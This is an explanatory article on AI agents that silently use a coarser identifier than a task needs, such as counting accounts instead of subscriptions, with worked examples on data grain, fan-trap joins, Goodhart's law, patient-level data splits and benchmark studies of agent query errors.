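# When an AI agent uses a coarser identifier than the task requires

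## What it means to substitute a coarser identifier

An AI agent substitutes a coarser identifier when its task requires it to distinguish between things and it uses a label that groups some of them together. For example, a firm that sells subscriptions asks an agent what share of its customers cancelled in March. The firm will put the figure into a contract whose parties have agreed to count subscriptions. Each row of the firm's data has both an account number and a subscription number, and one account can hold several subscriptions. The request doesn't specify which to count. The agent counts accounts and returns a percentage, which the firm copies into the contract.

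The figure is wrong only because of what the contract is about, and nobody notices the error. The query runs, the percentage of accounts is correct, and it looks like the kind of answer the firm wanted. The choice was also understandable. In ordinary speech, a customer is closer to an account than to a subscription, and a newly hired analyst could easily have done the same.

### The terms

An agent here is a large language model that acts through software tools. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model reads a request, picks a tool such as a database query or a payment function, fills in the tool's parameters and gets the output back. Then it calls another tool, asks the user for clarification, or gives its final answer. So the agent in the example could have asked which number to count, or said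 in its answer which one it had counted.

An identifier is a label that shows which thing a record or an action refers to, such as an account number, a computer's host name, or a ZIP code. Account numbers are coarser than subscription numbers because each subscription belongs to exactly one account, while an account can have several subscriptions. An agent that works with accounts therefore loses any differences between the subscriptions in each one. For example, an account that dropped one subscription in March and kept two has no obvious status. Anyone who counts accounts needs a rule for such cases, so an agent that chose to count accounts without saying so probably also chose a rule without saying so.

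In some pairs of identifiers, neither is coarser than the other. If two accounts can share a billing address, and one account can have two billing addresses, the groups defined by account and by address overlap without nesting, and the identifiers are misaligned.

The same thing can happen when an agent acts on something instead of counting it. For example, an agent that should restart one of two networked machines with the same host name will restart both if it sends the command to every machine with that name.

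Data engineers use the term "grain" for the level of detail at which one row or one count stands for one thing. Database designers have organised data warehouses around grain since the 1990s, but it lacked a mathematical definition, which *Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) sets out to provide. According to the paper, a grain is a declaration of what each element represents. Designers arrive at it by studying the domain, and they cannot simply infer it from the columns. The firm's table is compatible with either count, so an agent may not find the right level however closely it examines the data.

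The agent therefore has to settle the matter from the whole specification, which is everything it receives that bears on what the requester wants: the request, the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deployed the agent), any documents, and the schema, which lists the columns and the type of value in each. A task is underspecified when its specification fits two or more readings that lead to different results. As She and colleagues point out, this depends on context as well as wording. The same request may have only one reading if the contract is in the agent's folder, but if the contract is in a lawyer's inbox, the agent can't work out from the word "customers" which count is right.

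The share of accounts is a proxy for the share of subscriptions, which is the quantity that matters. A proxy is used because it is easier to obtain and usually moves with the quantity it replaces. Here both numbers are in the same row and take equal work to count, so the agent only avoids having to find out which count the firm needs.

A substitution is silent if it raises no error and the agent does not report it. If the agent had written "share of accounts" beside the percentage, the figure would still have been wrong for the contract, but a reader who knew the contract could have caught the mistake. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents in e-commerce, uses "silent error" for a closely related problem, in which a tool result differs from the correct one in a way that matters to the task, yet is plausible, fits the schema and carries no failure signal. In *RITE*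 the wrong values come from a tool, whereas in the subscription case the data are good and the agent chooses the wrong column.

### Why nothing breaks

The pattern in the subscription case also appears in plenty of other work. Nobody states which quantity the task requires. A similar one is available and looks right, and the output has the form everybody expected, so nobody has a reason to check it.

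*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes the same temptation among people who design measures for universities, medicine and public policy. They find it easier to collect data that is superficially related to their goal than to identify the data they need. In one example, nutrition researchers can ask people what they eat, which is cheap but inaccurate, or measure actual food intake, which requires fewer inferences to reach what they want to know.

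A database query at the wrong level can pass checks that would catch most other mistakes. Karayannidis works through a report that combines revenue from one table with units sold from another. The revenue table has a row for each customer, sales channel and date, while the units table has a row for each customer, product and date. An engineer joins the two on customer and date, which seems natural, and the database pairs every channel row with every product row for that customer on that day. Both totals come out too high. Yet the query compiles and runs, and it returns one line per customer and date, as the engineer intended. Tests on small samples don't reveal the error either when each customer has only one channel and one product per day, because the join then makes a single pair and the totals are right.

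The mistake in that report is the opposite one, because the join creates rows that are too fine, but the same lesson about testing applies to the subscription case. If the firm tests its agent on sample data in which every account holds one subscription, the two counts are equal, so the test passes whichever one the agent uses.

There is some direct evidence that getting a query to run does little to prevent errors of this kind. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes agents that turn plain-language questions into database queries over Chicago's crime records. One version checked its own queries and retried after a failure, and every query it produced executed. But in every configuration the researchers tried, four to six questions per run returned a wrong result. Most of these errors came from a different reading of an ambiguous question or from different query logic,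 and the retry loop couldn't correct them because the queries passed validation. These counts give no rate for coarser substitutions, since a different reading is a broader category than a wrong identifier, but they do show that such a substitution would end up among the queries that ran.

### Invention, mix-up and over-fine identification

Agents get identifiers wrong in other ways too, and it is worth keeping these apart from coarser substitution because they come to light differently.

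An agent may invent an identifier. The firm asks it to cancel a subscription, and it submits a subscription number that exists nowhere in the firm's records. This is often the least troublesome case, because a system that looks up a number and finds nothing will normally return an error. (If the made-up number happens to belong to somebody, the firm has a worse problem.)

In a mix-up, the agent picks the wrong thing at the right level of detail. For example, two dental practices called Northgate both have accounts, and the firm asks about one but the agent reports on the other. *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026), a paper on agents that decide which records refer to the same real-world thing, calls this "entity substitution" and describes a typical form of it, in which a prominent namesake displaces a less prominent target. The term is slightly confusing here, because the agent has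 substituted one account for another without changing the level of detail.

An identifier can also be too fine. If the agent counts cancellation events, a customer who cancelled a subscription, changed their mind and then cancelled again before the end of March is counted twice. Karayannidis describes this mistake more generally as grouping one level finer than intended, which leads to double-counting.

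The terms "merge failure" and "split failure" from *Constraining the Commit Boundary* fit the opposite errors of using too coarse and too fine an identifier. A merge failure represents distinct things as one, while a split failure represents one thing as several disconnected things. An agent that counts accounts merges subscriptions, while one that counts cancellation events splits them.

The framework of She and colleagues helps distinguish substituting a coarser identifier from inventing one. They propose checking three things before an agent's action takes effect: whether the tool is relevant to the task, whether each parameter value that should come from the context can be traced to the request or the output of an earlier tool call, and whether this is the only action that would pass the first two checks. An invented subscription number fails the second check, as does their example of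 an agent that transfers $300 when the user wrote $30. Counting accounts passes the second check because the account numbers are real and the agent found them in the firm's own table. It fails only the third, because counting subscriptions is equally well supported. A reviewer who asks where the account numbers came from will find a valid source and may well look no further.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much these differences matter to an agent that inherits a bad value. They took recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows, planted a plausible wrong value at a chosen point, and had ten language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, continue from there. In the three cases relevant here, the planted value was a category that was too broad or too narrow, a neighbouring category at the same level, or a similar but wrong entity. A model counted as noticing the error if it identified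 an anomaly and acted on it. Models noticed the wrong entity in about 26% of runs, the neighbouring category in 12%, and the category at the wrong level in 10%. They completed the task in about 51%, 20% and 14% of runs respectively.

The paper suggests this is because, in the experiment, a model can compare a wrong ID with the output of the tool that produced it, while a wrong category looks odd only to someone who has the context in mind. That seems plausible, and it fits the subscription case. But the wrong-level figure is based on only 17 planted errors, each tried on the ten models, and it combines categories that were too broad with categories that were too narrow. Because the experimenters planted the errors, the figure also doesn't show whether a model is better or worse at noticing a wrong level that it picked itself.

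### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people select on it or try to control it. It comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any regular pattern in statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something.

Most people know a later version of Goodhart's law, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own paper, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", is in the volumes from a conference on monetary economics held in Sydney in July 1975. The usual citation gives the year of the conference, but the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the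 volumes, dates them to 1976.

Whether this law covers the agent that counted accounts depends on where its boundary is drawn, and writers differ on that. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) draws it narrowly. It says the failure arises when somebody pursues a goal by optimising an imperfect proxy, which means that some feedback, whether incentive, reinforcement or selection, pushes the proxy up. Its opening case is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who wanted fewer rats paid a bounty for each rat tail. Tailless rats were soon running about the city, and some residents had begun to breed rats for the money. The bounty itself had changed how the number of tails related to the number of rats. An agent that runs one query to answer one request causes no comparable change, so the narrow definition excludes it.

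Manheim draws the boundary more broadly. He lists four causes of the failures associated with Goodhart. The first, difficulty finding data that suits the task, requires no optimisation. He also mentions under-specified goals, where people lose sight of what they meant to measure. Both descriptions closely fit the March request. But he is writing about metrics that people use to manage a system, so even on his account somebody usually has a stake in the metric's value.

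A simple model from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* helps clarify the disagreement. Write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. In the subscription case, M is the share of accounts that cancelled and G is the share of subscriptions. The discrepancy exists before anyone tries to change M. On the narrow view, Goodhart's law is about what happens once someone does try. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, suggests the same when it calls Goodhart's law a "misspecification-amplifying effect", since a misspecification has to exist before anything can amplify it.

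The narrow view is useful in practice because it separates two predictions. The first is that a coarser identifier gives a wrong figure whenever the groups behave differently from their members, with or without pressure. The second, Goodhart's law, is that pressure tends to make the figure less accurate. The firm's contract could easily create that pressure. If it ties a bonus to the cancellation figure, and an account counts as cancelled only when its last subscription ends, the sales team has a reason to talk departing customers into keeping one cheap subscription each. The account figure would then improve while customers went on cancelling their other subscriptions.

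## Working out which identifier a task needs

The best way to work out whether to count accounts or subscriptions is to look at the decision the output will inform, because the columns of the firm's table don't settle the question. The task needs the coarsest identifier that still separates the two things that whoever makes that decision must never confuse.

In the firm's case, the figure is used to decide what one party to the contract owes the other, and the parties agreed to base that on subscriptions. The figure must therefore treat a subscription that ended in March as separate from one that continued, even when the same customer holds both. The subscription number is the coarsest identifier that makes this possible. Both subscriptions have the same account number, so account numbers can't distinguish them. Invoice numbers could, if each invoice covers one subscription for one month,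 but they would also split a year of one subscription into twelve items, which the contract doesn't require.

A different decision can require a different identifier from the same table. Suppose the firm wants to send a farewell letter to every customer who has left altogether. It can use account numbers to distinguish these customers from those who still pay for something. If it mailed by subscription number, a customer who ended three subscriptions would get three letters. An output used for both decisions has to preserve every distinction that either one needs.

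Using the finest identifier available is good advice for storing data, because it never merges anything. In *Keep to the Grain in Dimensional Modeling*, Kimball (2007) tells designers of data warehouses to start from atomic records close to the original source rather than from aggregated data. Kimball Group, his consultancy, adds that designers can still declare a higher-level grain for the same source. Someone who has the subscription records can add them up by account, but couldn't recover them from a list of accounts.

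For an answer or an action, though, the finest identifier can be wrong. Karayannidis describes a real bug in a pipeline that received a full list of every order's lines each day. When somebody removed a line from an order, it stopped appearing in later lists. The pipeline looked up the latest record of each line. If an order had two lines on Monday and one on Tuesday, the latest record of the missing line was Monday's, so the pipeline restored the deleted line. It should have found the latest list for each order and taken the lines from that. To tell an order's current state from its earlier ones, the engineers had to track versions of the whole order.

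### Identifiers as functions

An identifier is a function that assigns a label to each thing. The function f maps each subscription to its subscription number, and g maps each subscription to its account number. Each function groups the subscriptions by label, so every subscription is in exactly one group.

Now g is coarser than f when there is a function h such that

g(x) = h(f(x)) for every x,

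and h gives the same result for at least two of f's labels. Here h is the lookup from subscription number to account number. Nobody could write a lookup in the other direction, since an account number doesn't determine a single subscription.

A coarser identifier g is still enough for a quantity if somebody can compute the quantity from what the data records about each of g's groups. Two situations that look the same group by group but differ in the quantity show that g is not enough. For example, suppose the firm's table of accounts records only whether the customer cancelled anything in March. An account that dropped one of its three subscriptions then looks the same as an account that dropped all three, so nobody can work out the number of cancelled subscriptions from this table.

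If the table instead records how many subscriptions each account held and how many it cancelled, anyone can calculate the percentage in the contract by adding up the two columns and dividing. Account identifiers are then enough for that calculation, although they still don't show which subscriptions ended.

The test for actions is slightly different. An identifier is enough for an action if the agent should act on either all or none of the things that share each identifier value. If it should act on only some of them, it can't use that identifier to select those without affecting the rest.

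### The subscription figures

Suppose the firm has 1,000 subscriptions in 800 accounts. Of these accounts, 700 hold one subscription each and 100 hold three. In March, 70 of the single accounts cancel, and 60 of the triple accounts cancel one subscription each. That makes 130 cancelled subscriptions. An agent could report any of these as the share of customers who cancelled:

| What the agent counts | Calculation | Result |
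|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions cancelled | 130 / 1,000 | 13% |
| Accounts that cancelled anything | 130 / 800 | 16.25% |
| Accounts that cancelled everything | 70 / 800 | 8.75% |
| Average share cancelled per account | (70 + 60 × ⅓) / 800 | 11.25% |

Only the first figure is right for the contract. The other three use accounts, and they fall both above and below the first, so nobody can correct for the substitution by assuming that a coarser identifier always shifts the rate in the same direction.

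Counting accounts instead of subscriptions gives the single accounts more weight, because they hold 70% of the subscriptions but make up 87.5% of the accounts. They cancelled 10% of their subscriptions, against 20% for the triple accounts, so the extra weight pulls the figure down from 13% to 11.25%. Counting accounts also requires deciding whether the 60 accounts that cancelled one subscription and kept two count as cancelled. The figure rises to 16.25% if they do and drops to 8.75% if they don't.

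Differences of this size can easily matter. If the contract grants a price cut once cancellations pass 15%, an agent that counts every account with any cancellation wrongly triggers the cut. If the threshold is 10%, counting only fully cancelled accounts wrongly denies it.

The figures can also agree by accident. If 80 single accounts cancel in a month and 20 triple accounts drop one subscription each, the firm loses 100 of its 1,000 subscriptions, and 80 of its 800 accounts cancel fully. Both rates are 10%, and a firm that compared the two methods that month might conclude they are interchangeable.

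Errors don't offset each other like this when the agent takes actions. Suppose the firm asks the agent to close whatever its customers cancelled in March, and the agent closes the account of everyone who cancelled. Those 130 accounts held 250 subscriptions, but the customers had cancelled only 130 of them. The agent ends 120 live subscriptions, two in each of the 60 triple accounts.

### Grain theory

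Karayannidis develops the same ideas for data pipelines, the chains of queries that turn raw records into reports. The theory starts from types. A type describes what a record contains, such as a customer's ID, name and email address. A type G is a grain of a type R if it meets two conditions:

- G and R correspond one to one, so each value of G picks out exactly one record.
- No smaller selection of G's fields would also do this.

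If the firm gives every customer a unique ID, the ID alone is a grain of the customer type. The ID and name together also identify one customer, but they fail the second condition because the name isn't needed. For ordinary tables, a grain is what database designers call a candidate key, a minimal set of columns that identifies each row.

The first condition depends on what the designer declared, not on the data, because every column identifies the row in a table with only one row. Karayannidis gives the example of a customer table that also contains an address, the date from which the details apply, and a creation date. The table could have one row per customer, one per version of a customer's details, one per version of each customer-address pair, or one per creation event. An agent that counts the rows gets the number of customers in the first case and something closer to the number of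 edits in the second.

A type can also have several grains that make the same distinctions. A weather observation might have a serial number, but the station and time also identify it. Karayannidis calls the serial number a surrogate grain, and the station and time a natural grain, because they show what the observation is about. This makes the natural grain more useful to an agent. Someone told that each row is "one station at one time" can tell whether that suits the question, which they couldn't do from serial numbers alone.

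Types can then be ordered by how fine they are. One type is at least as fine as another if a function maps the grain of the first onto the grain of the second. This is the function h from above, with the added condition that every label of the coarser type comes from at least one label of the finer type. Sometimes the columns show that such a function exists, as when the key of an order line includes the order number. Otherwise somebody has to declare it, for example by stating that each employee belongs to one department. Without the added condition, some of the firm's accounts might hold no subscription, and any count that began from the subscriptions would miss them.

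With this order in place, Karayannidis compares the grain a query produces with the grain its designer intended. Exactly one of four relations holds, and each has its own consequence. The examples assume that the firm intends one row per subscription:

| The result's grain | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the intended grain | The level of detail is right | One row per subscription |
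| Finer | Duplication: several rows for one intended thing | One row per subscription per month |
| Coarser | Lost detail, which no later step can recover | One row per account |
| Incomparable | Some distinctions added, others lost | One row per account per month |

Karayannidis calls misaligned identifiers "incomparable." The agent in the subscription case makes the error shown in the third row. But the comparison only works if somebody has declared the intended grain, which the March request does not do. The algorithm that Karayannidis builds on this comparison to check whole pipelines also needs a declared grain.

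A related mistake leaves a table with no clear grain. Suppose the agent selects the account number and status of every subscription but leaves out the subscription number. The result still has 1,000 rows, but some are identical. If the agent removes the duplicates, each of the 60 partly cancelled accounts keeps two rows, one marked cancelled and one marked live, and every other account keeps one. That makes 860 rows, of which 130, or 15.1%, are marked cancelled. This percentage is a share of neither accounts nor subscriptions.

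Karayannidis first set out grain theory in *Grain-Aware Data Transformations* (January 2026), but the parts that matter here don't depend on its more ambitious claims. For ordinary tables, the order of grains coincides with functional dependency, a relation that database theorists have studied since the 1970s. Karayannidis also tested the rule for the grain of a join on 22,303 configurations in a working database and found no violations. The theory doesn't cover every error. If a join silently discards rows that have no match in the other table, checking the grains alone won't reveal it, because the cause lies in the data.

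### The fan trap

A fan trap is a join that duplicates rows and so inflates the totals that someone computes from them. It is the usual way to end up with a grain finer than the intended one. Suppose the firm records what each account paid in March:

| Account | Paid |
|---|---|
| 17 | $90 |
| 18 | $30 |

A second table lists the subscriptions in each account:

| Account | Subscription |
|---|---|
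| 17 | 501 |
| 17 | 502 |
| 17 | 503 |
| 18 | 504 |

The agent wants payments and subscriptions side by side, so it joins the tables on the account number:

| Account | Subscription | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 501 | $90 |
| 17 | 502 | $90 |
| 17 | 503 | $90 |
| 18 | 504 | $30 |

The firm received $120, but the last column adds up to $300. Account 17 did pay $90, as its rows show, but the join lists that payment once for each of the account's subscriptions. Google Cloud's *Understanding symmetric aggregates*, a help page for the reporting tool Looker, gives a similar example in which three orders totaling $124.84 appear to total $223.44 after a join with the items in each order.

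*Symmetric Aggregates*, a post about Looker, lists three calculations that give the right result however the tables are joined: the maximum, the minimum and the number of distinct values. Duplicated rows can distort sums, averages and plain counts. In the joined table above, the largest payment is still $90 and there are still two distinct accounts, but the average payment has risen from $60 to $75.

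Karayannidis recommends bringing each table to the intended level before joining them. If the firm wants one row per account, the agent should first count the subscriptions in each account, which gives three and one, and then attach those counts to the payments. Looker instead counts each amount once per primary key, the column that identifies a row in the original table. Google Cloud notes that this relies on an analyst having specified the right key and relationship between the tables.

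An agent avoiding a fan trap can also make the opposite error. If it notices the repeated account numbers and counts distinct accounts instead, the duplicates disappear and the query looks more carefully written, but the agent has used a coarser identifier than the March request requires.

### Misaligned identifiers

Accounts and billing addresses are misaligned identifiers because no function h maps either one to the other. Suppose account 1 has billing addresses A and B, and account 2 has only address B. If the firm asks an agent to stop sending invoices to account 1, and the agent blocks address B, account 2 stops getting its invoices while account 1 still receives some at address A. Blocking by a coarser identifier would also have stopped invoices to other accounts, but it would have stopped all of account 1's.

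The same happens with figures. Suppose a firm needs the March cancellation rate within a city's limits but has only ZIP codes, and the one ZIP code that covers the city also includes some suburbs. The ZIP code has 100 subscriptions, 60 of them in the city, and 12 of the 100 ended in March. Its cancellation rate is 12%, but the city's could be anything from 0%, if all 12 were in the suburbs, to 20%, if all 12 were in the city. Only the individual addresses can narrow that range. This kind of mismatch mattered in Flint, Michigan, where ZIP codes included both homes that were on the city's water and homes that were not.

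Sometimes both tables contain what the task needs, but each makes distinctions the other doesn't. In Karayannidis's inflated sales report, for instance, one table separates channels and the other separates products. The report needed data by customer and date, which is the tables' finest common coarsening, the most detailed level that both can be added up to. The join instead produced data by customer, channel, product and date, which is their coarsest common refinement, the least detailed level that keeps every distinction in either table. An engineer can get the level the report needed by adding up each table to customer and date before joining.

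This method works for misaligned tables in general, as long as the coarser identifier they share still separates the cases the decision depends on. If the question is how many units each channel sold, summing by customer and date discards the channel, and you can't answer it from the two tables.

### When a coarser identifier does no harm

A coarser identifier is most clearly harmless when every group has exactly one member, as when each account can hold only one subscription. The agent should assume this only if the firm enforces it as a rule, because accounts that each happen to hold one subscription this month may hold more next month.

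A coarser identifier is also harmless for an action if whatever happens to one member of a group always happens to the rest. If customers could only cancel their whole account, closing the accounts of everyone who cancelled would end no live subscriptions. But the percentages could still differ. If the 60 triple accounts had cancelled all their subscriptions, the firm would have lost 250 of 1,000 subscriptions, or 25%, and 130 of 800 accounts, or 16.25%. The two rates are equal only if large and small accounts also cancel at the same rate, such as 10% of each.

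An agent can calculate some quantities exactly from coarser data by combining the values for each group. A firm's total is the sum of its accounts' totals, and its largest payment is the largest of its accounts' largest payments. An average also works if the table keeps each group's sum and number of members. The groups' medians aren't enough to calculate the overall median, because two datasets can have the same group medians but different overall medians.

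Finally, a wrong figure may leave the decision unchanged. Suppose somebody knows which accounts cancelled anything and how many subscriptions each account holds, but not how many subscriptions ended. The number that ended must be between 130 and 250, so the true rate is between 13% and 25%. If the contract's only threshold is 30%, the rate is below it and nobody needs the subscription records. If the threshold is 20%, the records are needed, because the true rate could be above 20% even though the account figure is 16.25%.

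### When a coarser identifier is better

Fine-grained groups often have too few members to support a conclusion. Suppose the firm wants to compare its 50 branches, each with 20 subscriptions, and the true chance of cancelling is 13% everywhere. If subscriptions end independently, the branches' cancellation rates will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points. A ranking of the branches would mostly reflect luck. Across five regions of 200 subscriptions each, the standard deviation falls to about 2.4 points. An agent that reports by region gives a more reliable answer to a less detailed question, which is reasonable as long as it says it has changed the question.

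Privacy rules sometimes require a coarser identifier. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes a method called Safe Harbor for removing identities from health records. Whoever releases the records must remove names, account numbers and most geographic detail below the state level. They may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if the area sharing those digits has more than 20,000 people, and they may put everyone aged 90 or over in one category. HHS accepts that this loses information and may limit how the data can be used.

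In such a case, the person setting the task must choose an identifier that is fine enough for the decision but coarse enough that recipients can't recognise individuals. A study that needs full ZIP codes can't meet both requirements under Safe Harbor, so the researchers must either change the question or use the other method HHS describes, in which an expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small.

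The expert also has to consider combinations of coarse data. HHS gives the example of releasing one data set with detailed locations and ages in five-year bands, and another with broad locations and ages in days. Anyone who could match records across the two sets would have both the detailed location and the exact age, so the expert must first make sure that nobody can.

In machine learning, a fair test can require a coarser identifier. Developers of a model that reads medical images hold back some of the images to test it on. If they pick those images at random, images of the same patient can end up in both the training data and the test data, and the model may score well partly because it was trained on other images of that patient. Developers usually prevent this by splitting the data by patient number, which is coarser than image number, so that all of a patient's images stay together.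 The procedure above leads to the same choice, because the test score informs a decision about whether to use the model on new patients, and the test should therefore include only patients who weren't in the training data.

It's easy to choose the wrong identifier even when the right one is available. *MalariaNet*, a paper on detecting malaria under a microscope, discusses a widely used set of 27,558 cell images from about 200 patient slides. Every file name contains the slide's identifier, yet researchers usually split the set by cell rather than by slide, and the first version of the paper did too. The same mistake is easy to make with dental X-rays. A full set for one mouth contains 14 to 20 images, according to Hashim, Gismalla and colleagues (2026) in *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*.

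The effect on reported accuracy could be large. According to *More slices, less truth*, a paper on classifying magnetic resonance images, studies that test on random images usually report more than 95% accuracy, while those that keep patients separate report 60% to 90%. These are different studies with different data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the split alone. For the malaria images, *MalariaNet* found no earlier work that had measured how much splitting by cell inflates results.

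Splitting by patient may also be too fine. If a developer wants to know how a model will perform at hospitals that contributed none of its training data, the test data has to come from such hospitals, because patients at the same hospital share its equipment and its ways of taking images. Of the 16 publications that Hashim and colleagues reviewed, only two used an external test set.

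## How often agents substitute, and why

The closest studies count a broader kind of error than using a coarser identifier: the agent's query runs but answers a different question from the one asked. One team found such errors in 65% of its requests. Another team, which used a newer model and had experts check the tasks for ambiguity, found that the model misunderstood what the answer should contain, or what each row should represent, in about 4% of tasks. Neither team counted coarser identifiers separately, so neither figure measures how often an agent counts, for example, accounts instead of subscriptions.

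### Queries that run but answer another question

Mahmud and Kandogan (2026), in *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, wrote 250 requests like those analysts get in finance, human resources and public safety. They dropped 14 as unworkable and gave the other 236 to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in 2024), which turned each request into a database query. The agent had the schema, a description of each column, summary statistics and sample values, but no guidance on how to analyse data in those three domains.

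The two researchers then read every query and its result. They counted a failure when the query was valid and ran, but reflected a different interpretation from the one in the request. This happened in 153 cases, or 65%. They sorted the failures into five classes:

| What the agent got wrong | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 28% | "Severe collisions" became collisions with at least 10 people injured |
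| Processes over time | 26% | "Sustained negative balance" became any balance below zero |
| Policies | 19% | "Reportable incident" became any incident above a threshold the agent took from the data |
| The role of a column | 14% | "Most demanding job titles" became the titles with the most rows |
| Derived quantities | about 13% | "Highest fatality rate" became the highest number of deaths |

The subscription case has no class of its own. It resembles a policy failure because a contract defines what the firm must count, but it could also go under derived quantities, which include calculations at the wrong level of aggregation. Mahmud and Kandogan assigned each failure to a single class, so the shares can't be used to count the failures that involved a wrong identifier.

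In some of the failures, the agent works at too fine a level rather than too coarse a one. An account has a sustained negative balance only if the balance stays below zero for some time, so the query must cover the account's history, but the agent checked one record at a time.

Even a corrected query can depend on what each row of the table represents. The researchers suggest ranking intersections by fatality rate, calculated as the number of deaths divided by the number of rows. This gives deaths per collision if each row is one collision. If the table had a row for each vehicle in a collision, the same query would still run without error but would give deaths per vehicle.

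The 65% warrants some caution because the researchers judged the queries themselves and report no check by independent raters. Some of their preferred answers are also debatable. For "unusually large withdrawals", the agent looked for amounts above 10,000, while the researchers suggest amounts more than two standard deviations above the average. The request specifies neither. Part of the 65% therefore reflects how vague the requests were. If the agent had stated its threshold, the reader could have objected.

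Mahmud and Kandogan also tested the agent on questions they hadn't written, from BIRD, a widely used benchmark for turning questions into database queries. It failed on 19 of 31 finance questions (61%). On 145 questions that BIRD's creators had labelled challenging, it produced 130 working queries, 88 of which (68%) answered a different question from the one asked. This suggests that the original requests weren't unusually hard. But the same people judged the same agent, so the results don't show whether other raters would agree or whether newer models do better.

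### Tasks with less ambiguity

In *DataSpace*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed much of the ambiguity from their tasks before testing any agents. Their benchmark has 410 tasks in finance, economics and healthcare. For each task, the agent gets a question and a folder of databases, documents and sometimes video, and has to return a complete table. Two experts solved each task without seeing the reference answer. If they disagreed with the answer or with each other, they repaired the task or dropped it.

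The best of six models, xAI's Grok 4.5, solved 66% of the 410 tasks. Li and colleagues then looked for the main cause of each of 136 of its failures. In 17 of them, the model had misformulated "the requested output or row grain". That is 12.5% of the failures they examined and about 4% of all tasks.

The number of coarser substitutions could be much lower, because this category also covers grains that are too fine and other misunderstandings of what the table should contain. It could also be somewhat higher if the auditors recorded some wrong groupings as calculation errors. Either way, the model far more often had the result it needed but added or left out columns in the final table, which happened in 60 failures.

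Clear tasks may well prevent most of these errors, but comparing the 4% with the 65% can't establish that, because the two studies used different models and different tasks and didn't count the same errors. Testing it would require giving the same agent a vague and a clear version of each task.

*DataSpace* found that all six models did 10 to 20 percentage points worse on tasks that required joining tables. Joins are also where the grain of a table most easily changes without anyone noticing, as in the fan trap. But tasks with joins may be harder for other reasons too.

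Accuracy also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. Li and colleagues ran the model MiMo-V2.5 in five harnesses, and its accuracy ranged from 31% to 46%. An error rate measured in one harness therefore may not hold in a firm's own.

### Reading one identifier and submitting another

An agent can find the right identifier and still use a different one. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to submit a bibliography for a literature review. A tool returned the name of the citation set, "cites_filtered_v3". The model had read everything else the task required, but it submitted a set called "cset_filtered_61", and the test system blocked the submission.

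In another run, the same model changed the logging settings of a service called "admin-api" and then had to create a task to validate the change. The tool required the service name, but the model entered the change request number, "CHG-DIAG-013", and the system rejected this call too. A service can go through many changes and a change can affect several services, so the two identifiers are typically misaligned.

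Lin and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations and don't describe either identifier as coarser. Their overall results suggest that such slips are uncommon. They tested ten combinations of model and harness on tasks that each required a single action. When agents completed the necessary research before acting, they succeeded in at least 93% of runs for nine of the combinations and in 83% for the other. Agents much more often acted before completing the research. This happened in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they took an action, depending on the combination.

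The benchmark caught both wrong identifiers because it had the correct value to compare them with. A real system often has no such value. A university's database would probably have accepted "cset_filtered_61" if it had been a valid set of citations there.

### Missing information

The simplest explanation for the March error is that nobody told the agent what to count. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) show that missing details can hurt an agent's performance. They took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks and altered one part of each task at a time: the user's request, the procedures to follow, the context from earlier steps, or the descriptions of the tools. Each alteration removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant, or introduced an error, making twelve kinds in all. All ten models did worse on the altered tasks in both benchmarks.

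On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks in everyday software, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other alteration. This comparison covers five of the ten models. A simulated user would have supplied the missing detail if asked, so the agent could still have succeeded, but agents often carried on without asking. On APEX-Agents, which has tasks from banking, consulting and law, the damage was spread more evenly, and mistakes in the procedures did slightly more harm than other alterations.

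Information can also be missing from the data. For example, a column called "cust_no" could hold account numbers or subscription numbers. In *OGDA*, Zhang, Tsang and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving an agent the meaning of each field helps. They had a language model explore a large collection of files and write an ontology, a guide to what the fields mean and how fields in different files relate. A second agent checked the guide against the data.

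The guide helped, seemingly because of its descriptions of meaning. On DiscoveryBench, a benchmark in which agents look for scientific hypotheses in data, an agent scored 11.7% without a guide, 11.6% with a guide that listed only the files' headers, and 17.1% with the full guide.

But making the guide available wasn't enough. On KramaBench, a set of 104 data analysis tasks, a standard agent scored 56.4%, and an agent that could choose to consult the guide scored 60.9%. The full system, which let the agent open a file only after it had inspected the description of the file's fields, scored 73.0%. Just over a quarter of the improvement therefore came from having the information, and the rest came only with a system that made the agent use it. The scores are for whole answers, so they don't show how many wrong identifiers the guide prevented.

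A definition may therefore do the firm little good if it is in a document the agent never opens. Anyone investigating a wrong figure should check whether the agent had access to the definition and whether it opened the document.

### The label at hand

Missing information explains why the agent could go wrong, but not why it chose accounts. A random choice would have been right about half the time. The agent may have used the label that was easiest to reach or the one people usually mean.

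The agent may use the account number because it is the first column in the table or a reporting tool's default grouping column. Or it may choose accounts because that is what "customers" means in everyday use. Rearranging the table could change the agent's choice in the first case, but only a change in the wording would change it in the second.

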